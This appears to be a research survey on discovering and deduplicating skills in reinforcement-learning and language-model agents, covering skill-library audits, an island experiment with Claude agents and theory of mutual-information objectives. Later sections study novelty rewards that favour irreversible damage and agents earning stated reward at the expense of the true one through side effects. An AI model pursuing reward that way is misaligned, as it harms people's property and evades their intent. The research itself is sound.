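A fresh classifier is a better test than the discriminator used in training. The evaluator fixes the skills, records new trajectories, trains a new classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Adding noise to the observations makes the test sensitive to distance. If the noise in each position reading has a standard deviation of one centimetre, even the best classifier can tell which of two skills a millimetre apart produced a single reading only 52 percent of the time, while skills three metres apart are still easy to tell apart. The evaluator sets the amount of noise according to how large a difference they are willing to ignore.

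Using several similarity functions can reveal duplicates that any single one would miss. For robots, these might compare end points, the states along the way, velocities and changes to objects. If two skills look alike under all of them, one is a strong candidate for removal. The evaluator should also report each formula, because the same name can refer to different formulas. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another.

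Untrained skills provide a baseline for every measure. Shafiullah and Pinto compared their results with a collection of random policies where appropriate, and Lintunen's score of 2.6 shows that such a baseline can be well above 1. The baseline should have the same number of skills and recording time as the trained skills, since both can change the score.

The most direct check is to test what each skill can achieve. Liu and colleagues did this by using a controller that chooses among fixed skills, and also by training a single skill further for each task. A good result with the controller doesn't prove that the whole set is useful, because the controller may rely on only two or three skills. To find redundant skills, an evaluator can remove one and see whether the agent can still reach the same goals. Each redundant skill should stay out while the rest are tested, because if two skills are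 exact copies, the agent can lose either one but may be unable to reach a goal after losing both.

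## Repetition in language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model can store a skill in a text file, either as a program to run again or as instructions to read before acting. The model's parameters stay the same, so whatever the agent has learned is in its files. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a stored skill into four parts: a condition under which it applies, a procedure, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which other skills can use it.

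The usual historical example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. According to Ding and colleagues, it proposes a task, writes code for it, revises the code using feedback from the game and checks the result itself. It then adds the code to a library for later tasks.

Near-duplicates in a library like this can be alike in wording, behaviour or both. Suppose the robot has two programs for pushing the ball around the edge of the floor. One lists all eight cells and the other calculates each next cell, so they may not share a line of code even though they do the same thing. Two long instructions that differ only in the words "north" and "south" are almost the same text, but they send the ball to opposite walls.

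A skill's wording matters because the agent usually finds skills through their text. If it retrieves three skills for each task and the library holds three copies of the best match, all three will be the same skill.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), researchers at MIT gave the coding assistant Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island, with no task or score. The island had platforms of different heights, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position and shape of everything as text, and it could walk, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. The first message it received was "Begin". Whenever it stopped, it received an automatic reply to continue with whatever it wanted to do.

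Thirteen agents started from the same state and ran for thirty hours each. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the assistant began a new session. Only each agent's files carried over, including a diary of events and a file of techniques.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, laid patterns on the ground, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Some also spent time doing nothing. One hopped around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground, and another set up ten cubes as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Twelve learned to get onto platforms by combining a jump with a walking command. The exception, agent 12, never got onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing with the cubes.

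### Counting activities with a fixed list

After watching recordings, the researchers drew up 25 labels: 20 specific ones, such as "pyramid", "bowling" and "constellation", and five catch-alls, such as "other sport". Claude Opus 4.7 divided each agent's transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and gave every stretch of activity on the island one label. Separately, it read the final memory files and noted which activities each agent had recorded. The researchers measured variety by how many different labels an agent had collected by a given hour.

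They note that a fixed list limits the variety this count can detect. The list names four sports, so an agent that tried all four and then invented ten more would gain only one more label. The list can also exaggerate variety. In the analysis of memory files, a tower of ten cubes received both the "tower" and "tall tower" labels, while a tower of nine received only the first.

Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the same island, instructions and time as the Claude agents, but both groups took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded a ground pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing their files than the Claude agents did. Each model ran inside a different coding program, so these differences could come from the model, the program or both.

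The researchers also compared three Claude models over ten hours, with thirteen agents per model. Another model, Claude Opus 5, scored episodes on four signs of play, one of which was returning to an activity in a changed form. On each sign, the total score of the Opus 4.7 agents was about five times that of the agents running on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models. These totals add up the scores of all episodes, so an agent that did more would score higher even if its episodes were no more playful.

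The main prompt described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers ran five more Opus agents with a much shorter prompt that left out this description, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The variety therefore doesn't seem to depend on telling the agent to be curious. But five runs and 25 labels could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect, and these agents still had memory files with instructions to record techniques.

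### What the agents could do afterwards

After the thirty hours, each agent got one hour on a fresh island for each of four goals. Thirteen new agents with empty memory files attempted the same goals.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
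| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, but almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals did not change significantly. The skill was therefore stored in those files. Because they erased every mention at once, the test doesn't show whether agent 2 had recorded the technique more often than it needed to.

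Some agents discovered that a cube thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the designers had not known was possible in their simulator. Erasing this technique from agent 1's files increased the time the agent needed to throw a cube onto the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

Files can also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased this claim. Agent 12 had written that jumping was useless for climbing and marked the claim as verified. It never climbed a platform in the tests either.

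These results show that experience helped, but not that varied experience helped more than repetitive experience would have. Testing this would have required a group of agents that spent the thirty hours on a single activity.

### Is a hexagram after a star a new skill?

From hour 15 to hour 30, agent 9 laid a different pattern on the ground every hour, using the same twelve cubes, the rock and the ring. It made a sundial, an X, a plus sign, a star, a three-armed spiral, an octagon and a hexagram, and then constellations such as Orion and Cassiopeia. Agent 12 drew figures in 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it read the list of shapes it had already built and chose one that wasn't on it, so every figure was novel by its own record.

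Whether these patterns are different skills depends on how one compares them, as with any set of skills. One could compare the positions of the cubes. Agent 9's program for the sundial placed twelve cubes in a circle with a radius of 6 units. To turn this into a hexagram of the same size, the agent could leave every second cube where it is, as the six points. It would then move the other six inwards by

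$$6 - \frac{6}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.5 \text{ units}$$

Counting labels gives a different result. A star and a hexagram could both be labelled "drawing", or both "mandala", the label for symmetric patterns. Orion adds the label "constellation", but a later Cassiopeia adds no new label. The list has five specific labels for ground patterns and one catch-all, so sixteen hours of new patterns can add at most six labels.

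The figures look even more alike when we compare the procedures for building them. Agent 12's program for arranging the cubes as a Christmas tree contains a list of twelve target positions and a general routine for fetching, carrying and placing a cube. With a different list, the same routine could produce another figure. This suggests that building figures is a single skill that takes the figure as its goal, just as one policy can take the robot to whichever corner it is given.

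But changing the figure takes more than changing the twelve positions. The program also specifies where to stand for each cube and which way to walk, because cubes already on the ground block the path. Agent 9 noted that its sundial program often needed manual help for this reason.

An evaluator could settle this by asking the agent for a figure it has never built. If the agent can lay the figure straight away, the hexagram was already within its abilities and added only another example. If it has to find a new route by trial and error, it learned something from the figure, though perhaps little that would help with the next one. Someone who wants an agent with many abilities would probably count the sixteen hours as one skill practised on many goals, while someone who wants the pictures themselves would count each one separately.

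### An audit of 216,938 stored skills

Much larger libraries come from existing documents. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 216,938 skills and checked them for copies. A language model wrote 114,565 of them from research papers, code repositories, websites and forums. The other 102,373 came ready-made from public GitHub repositories and ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. No agent in this project learned the skills by acting in a world, so the July 2026 audit is evidence about how copies accumulate in text libraries, not about what agents repeat when they explore.

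The audit split each skill's text into all its runs of five consecutive words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two texts, their *Jaccard similarity* is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. The library contains about 23.5 billion pairs of skills, too many to compare in full. Sha and colleagues therefore used MinHash, which puts all possible runs in 128 random orders and records which of a text's runs comes first in each. The share of orders in which two texts have the same first run estimates $J$. A further step picked out the likely pairs, and skills with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 formed near-duplicate clusters.

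| Part of the library | Skills | Share in near-duplicate clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model from documents | 114,565 | Less than 0.01% |
| GitHub, found by code search | 90,052 | 26.9% |
| GitHub, small curated set | 932 | 65.0% |
| ClawHub | 11,389 | 5.4% |
| Whole library | 216,938 | 11.5% |

The clusters contained 24,988 skills, and 9,831 skills (4.5 percent) had exactly the same text as another, apart from formatting. One set of instructions for editing PowerPoint files appeared in 41 repositories. Other copies were unfilled templates or differed only in version number and date.

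Although 11.5 percent of the skills have a close copy, fewer could be deleted, because one skill from each cluster would remain. If every cluster were a pair, removing the copies would shrink the library by about 5.8 percent. Larger clusters would allow more deletions.

### What word matching misses

A text of 100 words has 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle changes five runs, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs and $J$ is about 0.90. By this measure, a long instruction to push the ball north is a near-duplicate of a copy that says "south". Changing three words that are far apart lowers $J$ to 81/111, or about 0.73, and the copy is not detected. A full paraphrase may share no runs with the original.

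Sha and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on redundancy because their method misses paraphrases. This assumes that the matches it finds are redundant, but they aren't always. One of the repeated texts is only an instruction to follow the instructions in another file. Two skills with this text could lead to entirely different procedures if the files they refer to differ.

The tiny rate of repeated text among the skills written by a language model also does not show that the model rarely repeated its advice. The model worked from a different document each time, or from a different aspect of the same paper, so two papers that use the same statistical method could produce two skills with the same advice in different words.

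Code can vary even more than prose. Two programs that do the same thing may use different variable names, put independent steps in a different order, or use a formula instead of a list. Running programs in the same situations and comparing the results would reveal many such duplicates, and would show that the "north" and "south" versions differ. But matching results in a few situations don't prove that two programs always give the same results, and a written instruction has no fixed result because an agent has to interpret it.

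Another option is to compare meanings with an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sha and colleagues tried seven such models with the same cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the share of skills flagged as near-duplicates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. They read some of the pairs with the highest similarity scores and found different skills on related topics, so they rejected this method.

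### Redundancy checks in current systems

Systems from 2026 use several other checks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested merging by embedding similarity and pruning by use in an agent that repeatedly improves its own programs. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model review written skills for designing simulated soft robots. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords to look for an existing skill that does the same task. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retires skills with poor results and allows only one skill per name.

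| Check | Used by | Duplicates it can miss | Skills it can wrongly lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at an embedding similarity of 0.8 or more | Tam and colleagues | The same procedure in very different words | Similar notes with one important difference |
| Delete after five rounds without use | Tam and colleagues | Copies the agent keeps selecting | Skills for rare situations |
| Ask a model whether two skills share a principle | Wang and colleagues | Copies the model takes for different ideas | Different ideas the model takes for copies |
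| Search by keyword for the same task | Shen and colleagues | Copies described in other terms | Variants with a similar description |
| Unique names and a score for results | Hu and colleagues | Copies with different names | Good skills used mostly on hard tasks |

Tam and colleagues compared merging and deleting recorded lessons in otherwise identical agents, using three language models and two kinds of task. The agents wrote either programs for machine-learning competitions or fast code for graphics processors. Compared with a library of lessons that only grew, deletion improved the results by 4.1 percent on average and merging by 2.2 percent. Deletion did better than merging in all six combinations of model and task, but by at most half a percentage point on the competitions.

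Merging sometimes removed the detail that made a lesson useful. In one competition, the agent had recorded exactly which expression lacked a closing parenthesis. Successive merges turned this into general advice about balancing brackets. When the error came back at attempt 79, the agent retrieved only the general advice, left the faulty expression unchanged and failed again.

The similarity cutoff is only part of the cause. The merging instructions also required the language model to remove problem-specific details and replace repeated values with general parameters. A cutoff of 0.8 is still risky for a library about a single task, because all its lessons concern related topics, which caused the embedding models' errors in the SkillCenter audit.

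The agent deletes a skill after five rounds without use, regardless of how similar it is to other skills. If the agent always picks one of two copies, the other is therefore deleted. In the competitions, this left the agent running on gpt-oss-120b with 31 skills at the end of a run, compared with 312 when it deleted nothing. Far fewer skills survive when a model seldom uses its library. GPT-6 Sol selected only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, or about three over five attempts, so on average no more than three older skills could survive at any time.

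The experiment couldn't show the main drawback of deletion, because every task began with an empty library. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent cannot recover a deleted skill for a later task. If Agent 9 on the island had deleted every technique it hadn't used for five hours, it could have lost its route up the Spire while it was drawing. An agent without a task may stop using a skill for a long time only because its interests have changed.

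In the robot-design system, the language model merges skills that it classifies as describing the same structural principle. The library for a walking robot settled at five types of body, including "twin-spine-frame" and "side-braced-spine". All five stayed in use, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that merging removed redundancy without reducing the library to one template. But an agent can keep using two copies of one idea, so continued use doesn't prove that the five are different. The system keeps the rules and evidence from the skills it merges, which makes a bad merge easier to notice.

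Shen and colleagues built a library of 286 scientific skills. For 71.1 percent of the skills they had collected, a keyword search of public libraries found nothing that did the same task, so they counted those skills as novel. This figure is probably too high. If the search missed an existing skill, perhaps because its description used other terms, a duplicate of that skill was counted as novel.

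The score that Hu and colleagues use can protect duplicates. After each round of tasks, the system updates a skill's usefulness $u$ as

$$u \leftarrow (1-\alpha)u + \alpha \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward on the tasks for which the agent retrieved the skill, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score changes. Every skill retrieved for a task gets the same credit. If the agent always retrieves two copies together and earns an average reward of 0.9, both scores approach 0.9 and neither copy is at risk. A retired skill can also return under a new name, since the system blocks only the old one. As a further safeguard, the system accepts a change to the library only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks, but an agent without a task has no such set.

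### The same ideas again

If a language model keeps proposing the same thing, repetition can begin before anything enters a library. On Shah and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, a model trained in the ordinary way did no better with four extra attempts. Models also repeat what people have written, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts found in machine-written research proposals.

The island agents show how copies of one model can arrive at similar ideas even when they can't see what the others have built. Agent 9 built a sundial, agent 12 built a clock, and agent 10 built a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand at four o'clock. Agents 9 and 12 also each made a heart.

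The island probably contributed to the repetition, because twelve identical cubes suit a clock face. Rerunning the experiment with eleven or thirteen cubes would help separate the model's influence from that of the objects. The agents also spent their time very differently, so they were not simply repeating one another. But thirteen copies of a model don't come up with ideas independently, and a larger group may add less variety than its size suggests.

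A record of earlier work can reduce repetition within one agent, as agent 12's list did. The prompts in Wang and colleagues' robot-design system include earlier changes to the same design and also require each new change to be structurally different. The system tests 25 designs in each generation, 15 proposed by the language model and 10 produced by random mutation, so part of the search doesn't depend on what the model tends to propose.

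The SkillCenter audit also suggests caution about counts of a model's different ideas. A count that relies on one embedding model and one cutoff could be very different for the same ideas with another embedding model. A more reliable study would repeat the count with several embedding models and ask people to sort a sample of the ideas by hand.

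## Whether varied skills are useful or safe

Removing near-duplicates from a collection is worth the trouble only if the remaining variety has some use. Researchers usually defend variety as preparation for later tasks:

1. Nobody knows which tasks the agent will face.
2. A varied set of skills probably contains one close to what a given task needs.
3. The variety that the agent's reward measures is roughly the variety that tasks call for.

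If all this is true, an agent that practises varied skills before it is given a task should learn that task faster. The argument leaves out any damage the skills might do.

### How little designers know about later tasks

The mathematical case for varied skills assumes that designers know much less about an agent's future tasks than they usually do. Someone who builds a household robot, for example, may not know which cupboards it will have to open, but can be fairly sure that nobody will want it to lie on its back and wave its legs.

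Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, studied an agent that learns skills first, then receives a reward function and uses whichever skill scores best. They drew the reward for each state independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so no state was more likely to matter than another. For a finite number of states, they proved that the best skill's average score is at least

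$$\frac{I(Z;S)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{I(Z;S)}{2}$$

where $I(Z;S)$ is the mutual information between skills and states in nats, and $c$ is about 0.8. An agent that chose its skill before seeing the reward would average zero. Suppose the robot in the nine-cell room has two skills, each of which stays in its own cell. The mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so the guaranteed average is about 0.34. The actual average in this case is 1.69, so the guarantee is a loose one.

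Ji and colleagues prove that when tasks favour some differences over others, mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the choice of skill makes almost no difference to the score. For example, a robot with many ways of crossing a room gains little from them if all its later tasks only involve operating a lamp.

### The corners of what an agent can achieve

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses geometry to work out which policies an agent learns by maximising mutual information. It describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. With three states, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle. An agent can reach any point on the line between two policies by choosing randomly between them at the start, so the achievable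 points form a shape with flat sides and corners.

A policy's score on a task is the average reward of the states, weighted by these shares. Some corner always gives the highest average, and every corner is best for some reward function. An agent with a skill at each corner would therefore have an optimal policy for any task whose reward depends only on the state.

Mutual information does not lead to such a complete set. Suppose the robot divides its time between the ball, the lamp and the screen, and everything it can achieve is a mixture of these three policies:

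| Policy | Ball | Lamp | Screen | Divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.06 bits |

The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's distribution and the average distribution over all skills. To maximise it, the agent uses only the policies farthest from that average. Here it uses A and B equally often and never uses C. If a later task rewarded time at the screen, C would score twice as high as A or B, but the agent would not have learned it.

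All the skills the agent uses have the same divergence from the average, so they lie on a kind of circle around it. Unless an unusual number of corners lie on that circle, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. In the nine-cell room, the limit is nine skills, and giving the agent more labels would only produce duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states, which here is $4^9$, or 262,144.

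Eysenbach and colleagues also found something that maximising mutual information does well. Suppose the agent starts from a state distribution $\rho$ and moves to a new one, $\rho^*$, after it learns the reward. It pays for the reward it still misses, called regret, and for the size of the change:

$$\min_{\rho^*}\ \big[\text{regret}(\rho^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\big]$$

An adversary can make the rewards so large that the agent has to move all the way to the best corner. The farthest it might have to move is then the divergence from $\rho$ to the farthest corner. Starting from the average of A and B, this is 0.45 bits. Starting from A, it is 2.1 bits, because the task might require B. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart and puts their average where the farthest corner is as close as possible, which makes the average the best starting point against a worst-case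 reward.

This result assumes a finite number of states, skills that share no parameters, and an agent that can adjust its state distribution directly. Real agents adjust the parameters of a policy and have to explore to find out which states the new policy reaches. A change in the state distribution that is small when measured in bits may therefore be hard to learn.

### Starting from the nearest skill

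In practice, most agents continue training from one of their skills rather than from the average of them all. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the *worst-case adaptation cost*. This is the largest divergence, across all tasks, between a task's best state distribution and that of the closest learned skill.

High mutual information does not guarantee a low cost. If five corners lie on the circle, several sets of three skills can share the maximum mutual information, including one in which two skills are almost the same. That set leaves more of the corners without a skill nearby. Yang and colleagues propose scoring a set by its least separable skill. They show that raising this score can reduce the worst-case cost, because it rules out such near-copies.

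They also tried rewarding the sum of the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills. The best solutions still lie at corners, but no longer on a single circle, so the agent can find corners that maximizing mutual information misses. However, it can also put two skills at the same corner, and greater distance between skills does not always make adaptation easier. Suppose five corners lie along a shallow arc, at positions −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5, and the agent can learn two skills. If it chooses the two ends, the remaining corners are 4.3 units from the nearest skill on average. If it chooses 0 and 5, its skills are half as far apart, but the average falls to 2.3.

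Another of their methods adds one skill at a time, choosing each to be as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones. In theory, it finds every corner exactly once. But even in the nine-cell room, a complete set could contain up to 262,144 skills, so an agent in a larger world would have to leave most of them out.

### Evidence from later tasks

On the benchmark of 12 robot tasks, the best skill-discovery methods beat a method that led the agent to visit a wide range of states, without making its skills distinct, by only 6 to 10 percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from broad experience rather than distinct skills.

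*COLLIE* gives a more direct test, because it measures what skills achieve without further training. COLLIE adds a small amount of feedback to METRA, the method that rewards skills for reaching states many steps apart. A simulated ant had to move around while avoiding forbidden areas, and it was penalized for entering them.

| Task | METRA, average skill | METRA, best skill | COLLIE, average skill | COLLIE, best skill |
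|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a hole | 224 | 1,193 | 651 | 1,252 |
| Stay in the north | −1,897 | 1,249 | 1,054 | 1,460 |
| Stay within a range | −1,149 | 265 | −913 | 674 |

METRA's best skill for staying in the north scored 86 percent as high as COLLIE's, so its varied set did contain a skill close to what the task needed. But a skill picked at random would have done very badly, and an agent collects penalties while trying out skills to find the best one. When the permitted area was small, METRA's best skill scored only slightly higher than the 245 points of DIAYN, whose skills hardly moved the ant.

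Tasks often require several skills in a row. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports significantly better results than other unsupervised methods on complex tasks when each part of a skill controls a different part of the world. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) trained skills that each change a single variable, such as whether the agent holds a particular tool. They counted how many different states the agent could reach by chaining skills in a grid of four rooms with four tools. Focusing the skills increased this number by a factor of 2.7 for DIAYN and 5.3 for variational intrinsic control. If one skill picks up a hammer and another picks up a wrench, the agent can get both tools by using the two skills in turn, provided neither skill undoes the other's effect.

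### Variety that nobody needs

The argument for preparation also depends on the agent's reward measuring a useful kind of variety. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to perform 100 skills. The reward rose fastest when the discriminator could observe everything about the robot's motion, including its 12 joints, but most of the resulting skills were just standing still in different poses.

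| What the discriminator observes | State coverage |
|---|---|
| Speed and turning | 42.9% |
| Speed, turning and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these and the joints | 22.2% |
| The same information, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The split helps because a distinctive pose makes a skill identifiable only to the discriminator that receives joint data. For the other two to tell skills apart, the skills must also differ in speed or turning, and in tilt. But the coverage score includes only speed, turning and tilt, so it doesn't measure variety in poses. Someone who wanted a robot that could hold 100 poses might prefer the set of skills with the lowest score.

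Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills within an arbitrarily small region. Suppose a task's reward changes by at most 1 point per metre, and a thousand skills all stay within a millimetre of one another. Their mutual information can be nearly 10 bits, but the best skill earns at most 0.001 points more than any other. The paper's guarantee for a finite number of states avoids this problem by assuming that the rewards of neighbouring states are unrelated, which makes every difference between states equally likely to matter.

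### Steering with games and language

Having the agent practise its skills in a game can produce more useful variety. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that mutual information mainly labels behaviours and that something else has to determine which behaviours are worth labelling. They used two-player games, including sumo wrestling between ants, air hockey between robot arms and boxing between humanoids. A high-level policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy carries it out. Both receive a reward for playing well against earlier versions of the agent, and the low-level policy also receives a discriminator reward.

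To measure variety, Rho and colleagues had a language model describe videos of the skills, then calculated how far apart the descriptions were in meaning. The average distance was about twice that of the best method without a game for the ant and the humanoid, and 28 percent higher for the robot arm. Five people, two of them authors, then used the skills as buttons to steer the robots through mazes and push a cube. After at most five minutes of practice, they succeeded in at least 84 percent of attempts on each task.

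The agent in this method does receive an external reward, which comes from the game. The game's rules don't specify which skills to learn, but they limit which ones are worth learning. Rho and colleagues point out that a boxing robot, for example, is unlikely to learn to handle small objects.

An earlier method, Language-Guided Skill Discovery, uses a language model to describe states, and the agent seeks skills whose descriptions differ in meaning. Two nearly identical poses could therefore count as one. The method becomes impractical for complex bodies because it needs descriptions throughout the space the agent explores.

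### Damage is also new

A reward for new or distinct outcomes does not depend on whether the outcome is harmful. Suppose the robot can break the lamp. It has never visited a state with a broken lamp, so a count bonus gives it the full reward. If only one of four skills breaks the lamp, a discriminator can identify that skill from the broken lamp at every later step, and the skill receives a reward of 2 bits each time.

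Irreversible damage can make a skill easier to distinguish than a harmless change would. DIAYN encourages random actions, which might switch a lit lamp off again but cannot mend a broken one. A novelty reward gives the robot a reason to spare the lamp only while the robot can still experience something new with the lamp intact. In a simulator, the lamp is usually restored before the next attempt, so the damage has no lasting effect.

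### Penalising side effects

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a skill's *side effects* as the expected number of variables outside its target that differ between its start and its end:

$$\text{side effects} = \sum_{j \notin V} P\big(\text{end}_j \neq \text{start}_j\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of target variables, and $\text{start}_j$ and $\text{end}_j$ are the values of variable $j$ before and after the skill. If an agent using a skill for collecting food tramples a plant in 30 percent of runs and always ends up somewhere other than where it started, the skill has 1.3 side effects on average. The skill's reward is its usual reward, applied only to the target variable, minus a penalty for changes to the others.

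DUSDi instead addresses side effects by trying to make the other variables uninformative about which skill the robot is using. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a robot arm next to a cup of coffee. If every movement of the gripper knocks the cup over, the spilled coffee reveals nothing about the skill, so the robot satisfies DUSDi's objective.

They tested both methods in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent collects resources near delicate plants. In the other, it has to walk through mud to reach treasure and then tracks the mud across the floor. The later task rewarded collecting the items and reaching a corner (clean, in the mud world), but didn't penalize damage to the plants or the floor. Agents with focused skills did well on the true reward, which also counted that damage, while agents with DUSDi's skills or ordinary skills earned the stated reward at the expense of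 the true one. When the mud task's reward also required a clean floor, focused skills trained without the penalty failed.

The method needs a list of variables, so it does not protect anything missing from the list. It also compares only the start and end of a skill, which allows harm that the agent reverses before the skill ends. The penalty does not apply to a skill's own target. In the plant world, the researchers assigned skills to the resources and to the agent's position, but none to the plants. If they had given each plant its own skills, the agent could have earned reward by trampling it.

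### Learning from examples and preferences

People can show the agent what they want instead of listing variables. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) trains a network on videos of desired and undesired behaviour and uses its output to steer skill discovery. The videos don't need action or reward labels, but in the experiments they had to come from the same environment as the agent, and such videos are often hard to get. *COLLIE* also describes two methods by Hussonnois and colleagues, from 2023 and 2025, in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a model learns their preferences. The 2023 method guides skills towards preferred regions, and the 2025 one aligns the skills themselves with human values.

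COLLIE needs less feedback. For most tasks, it uses 40 short clips that a teacher has labelled bad, neutral or good. It places each new state on METRA's map and finds the distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. It then multiplies METRA's reward by

$$w = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

With distances of 2, 1 and 0, a state close to a good example has a weight of 1.58. Reversing the distances gives a weight of 0.42.

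The table shows the number of safe places each method's skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones.

| Method | Ant, north only | Ant, limited range | Ant, hole | Humanoid, hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| METRA | −1,426 | −1,247 | 1,179 | 22 |
| Variant of *Do's and Don'ts* | 1,307 | −428 | 1,132 | 76 |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 362 | 1,149 | 81 |
| Hand-written guidance | 1,381 | 621 | 1,296 | 75 |

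METRA does worst where much of the floor is forbidden, because it travels far in every direction. DIAYN avoids danger by barely moving. The variant of *Do's and Don'ts* used feedback collected during training instead of expert videos, so its scores may understate how well the original method performs.

The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the rules, and real people would make more mistakes. Making some labels near the safety boundary random lowered COLLIE's score for the north task to 1,084. Using only 10 labels lowered it to 801, with very large differences between runs.

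The method also assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable, which is false at the edge of a cliff. Its weight is never negative, so a robot can still earn reward for crossing a bad area. The teacher labels what the robot has already done, so the robot has to enter a dangerous area before the teacher can mark it as bad. The scores measure only the finished skills, so they don't show how safe the training was.

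### Do safety limits narrow exploration?

Any limit on what an agent may try could prevent it from discovering something valuable. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, for example, the robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it, so a teacher who labelled those moves "bad" would have blocked the only route.

The usual reply is that good limits remove only regions nobody wants, which leaves the agent more time for the rest. In the four-room grid, focused skills reached far more states than ordinary ones despite a penalty for side effects, which gives this some support. But DUSDi's skills reached about as many without the penalty, so the gain seems to come from targeting one variable at a time rather than from the penalty, which at least did no visible harm.

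The reply also assumes that someone can draw the boundary accurately. On the limited-range task, COLLIE scored 362, compared with 621 for hand-written guidance, so its approximate boundary either excluded useful places or let in dangerous ones. Limits are easiest to justify when they rule out irreversible damage, which people can often recognise in advance. They are much harder to justify when "bad" just means unpromising, because an agent explores partly to find out what is promising.

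### Predictability and oversight

These experiments involve small worlds where people can list the dangers. Hughes and colleagues, who define open-endedness as a continuing supply of novel and learnable artifacts, expect oversight to become harder as systems grow more general. Open-ended systems often have no clear objective that a designer could change, and they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". No one yet knows how to steer such a system without ending its open-endedness. The danger is greater if the system acts on its discoveries immediately, as a robot does.

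They argue that safety and usefulness partly coincide here. If people can no longer understand what the system produces, they can't guide it or learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended for them. A system without direction might also spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless proteins. They therefore want such a system to help people keep up and to point out unexpected results that may matter. They consider solutions to these problems minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building.

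A system can meet their definition without being predictable enough to supervise. For the earlier observer, whose error on artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts is $T-t$, the error on each artifact shrinks as it gets closer, but the error on the artifact ten steps ahead is always 10, however long the observer watches. That may be enough for a system that proposes theorems, since people can check each one before using it, but a robot that can break things needs its actions checked before it takes them.
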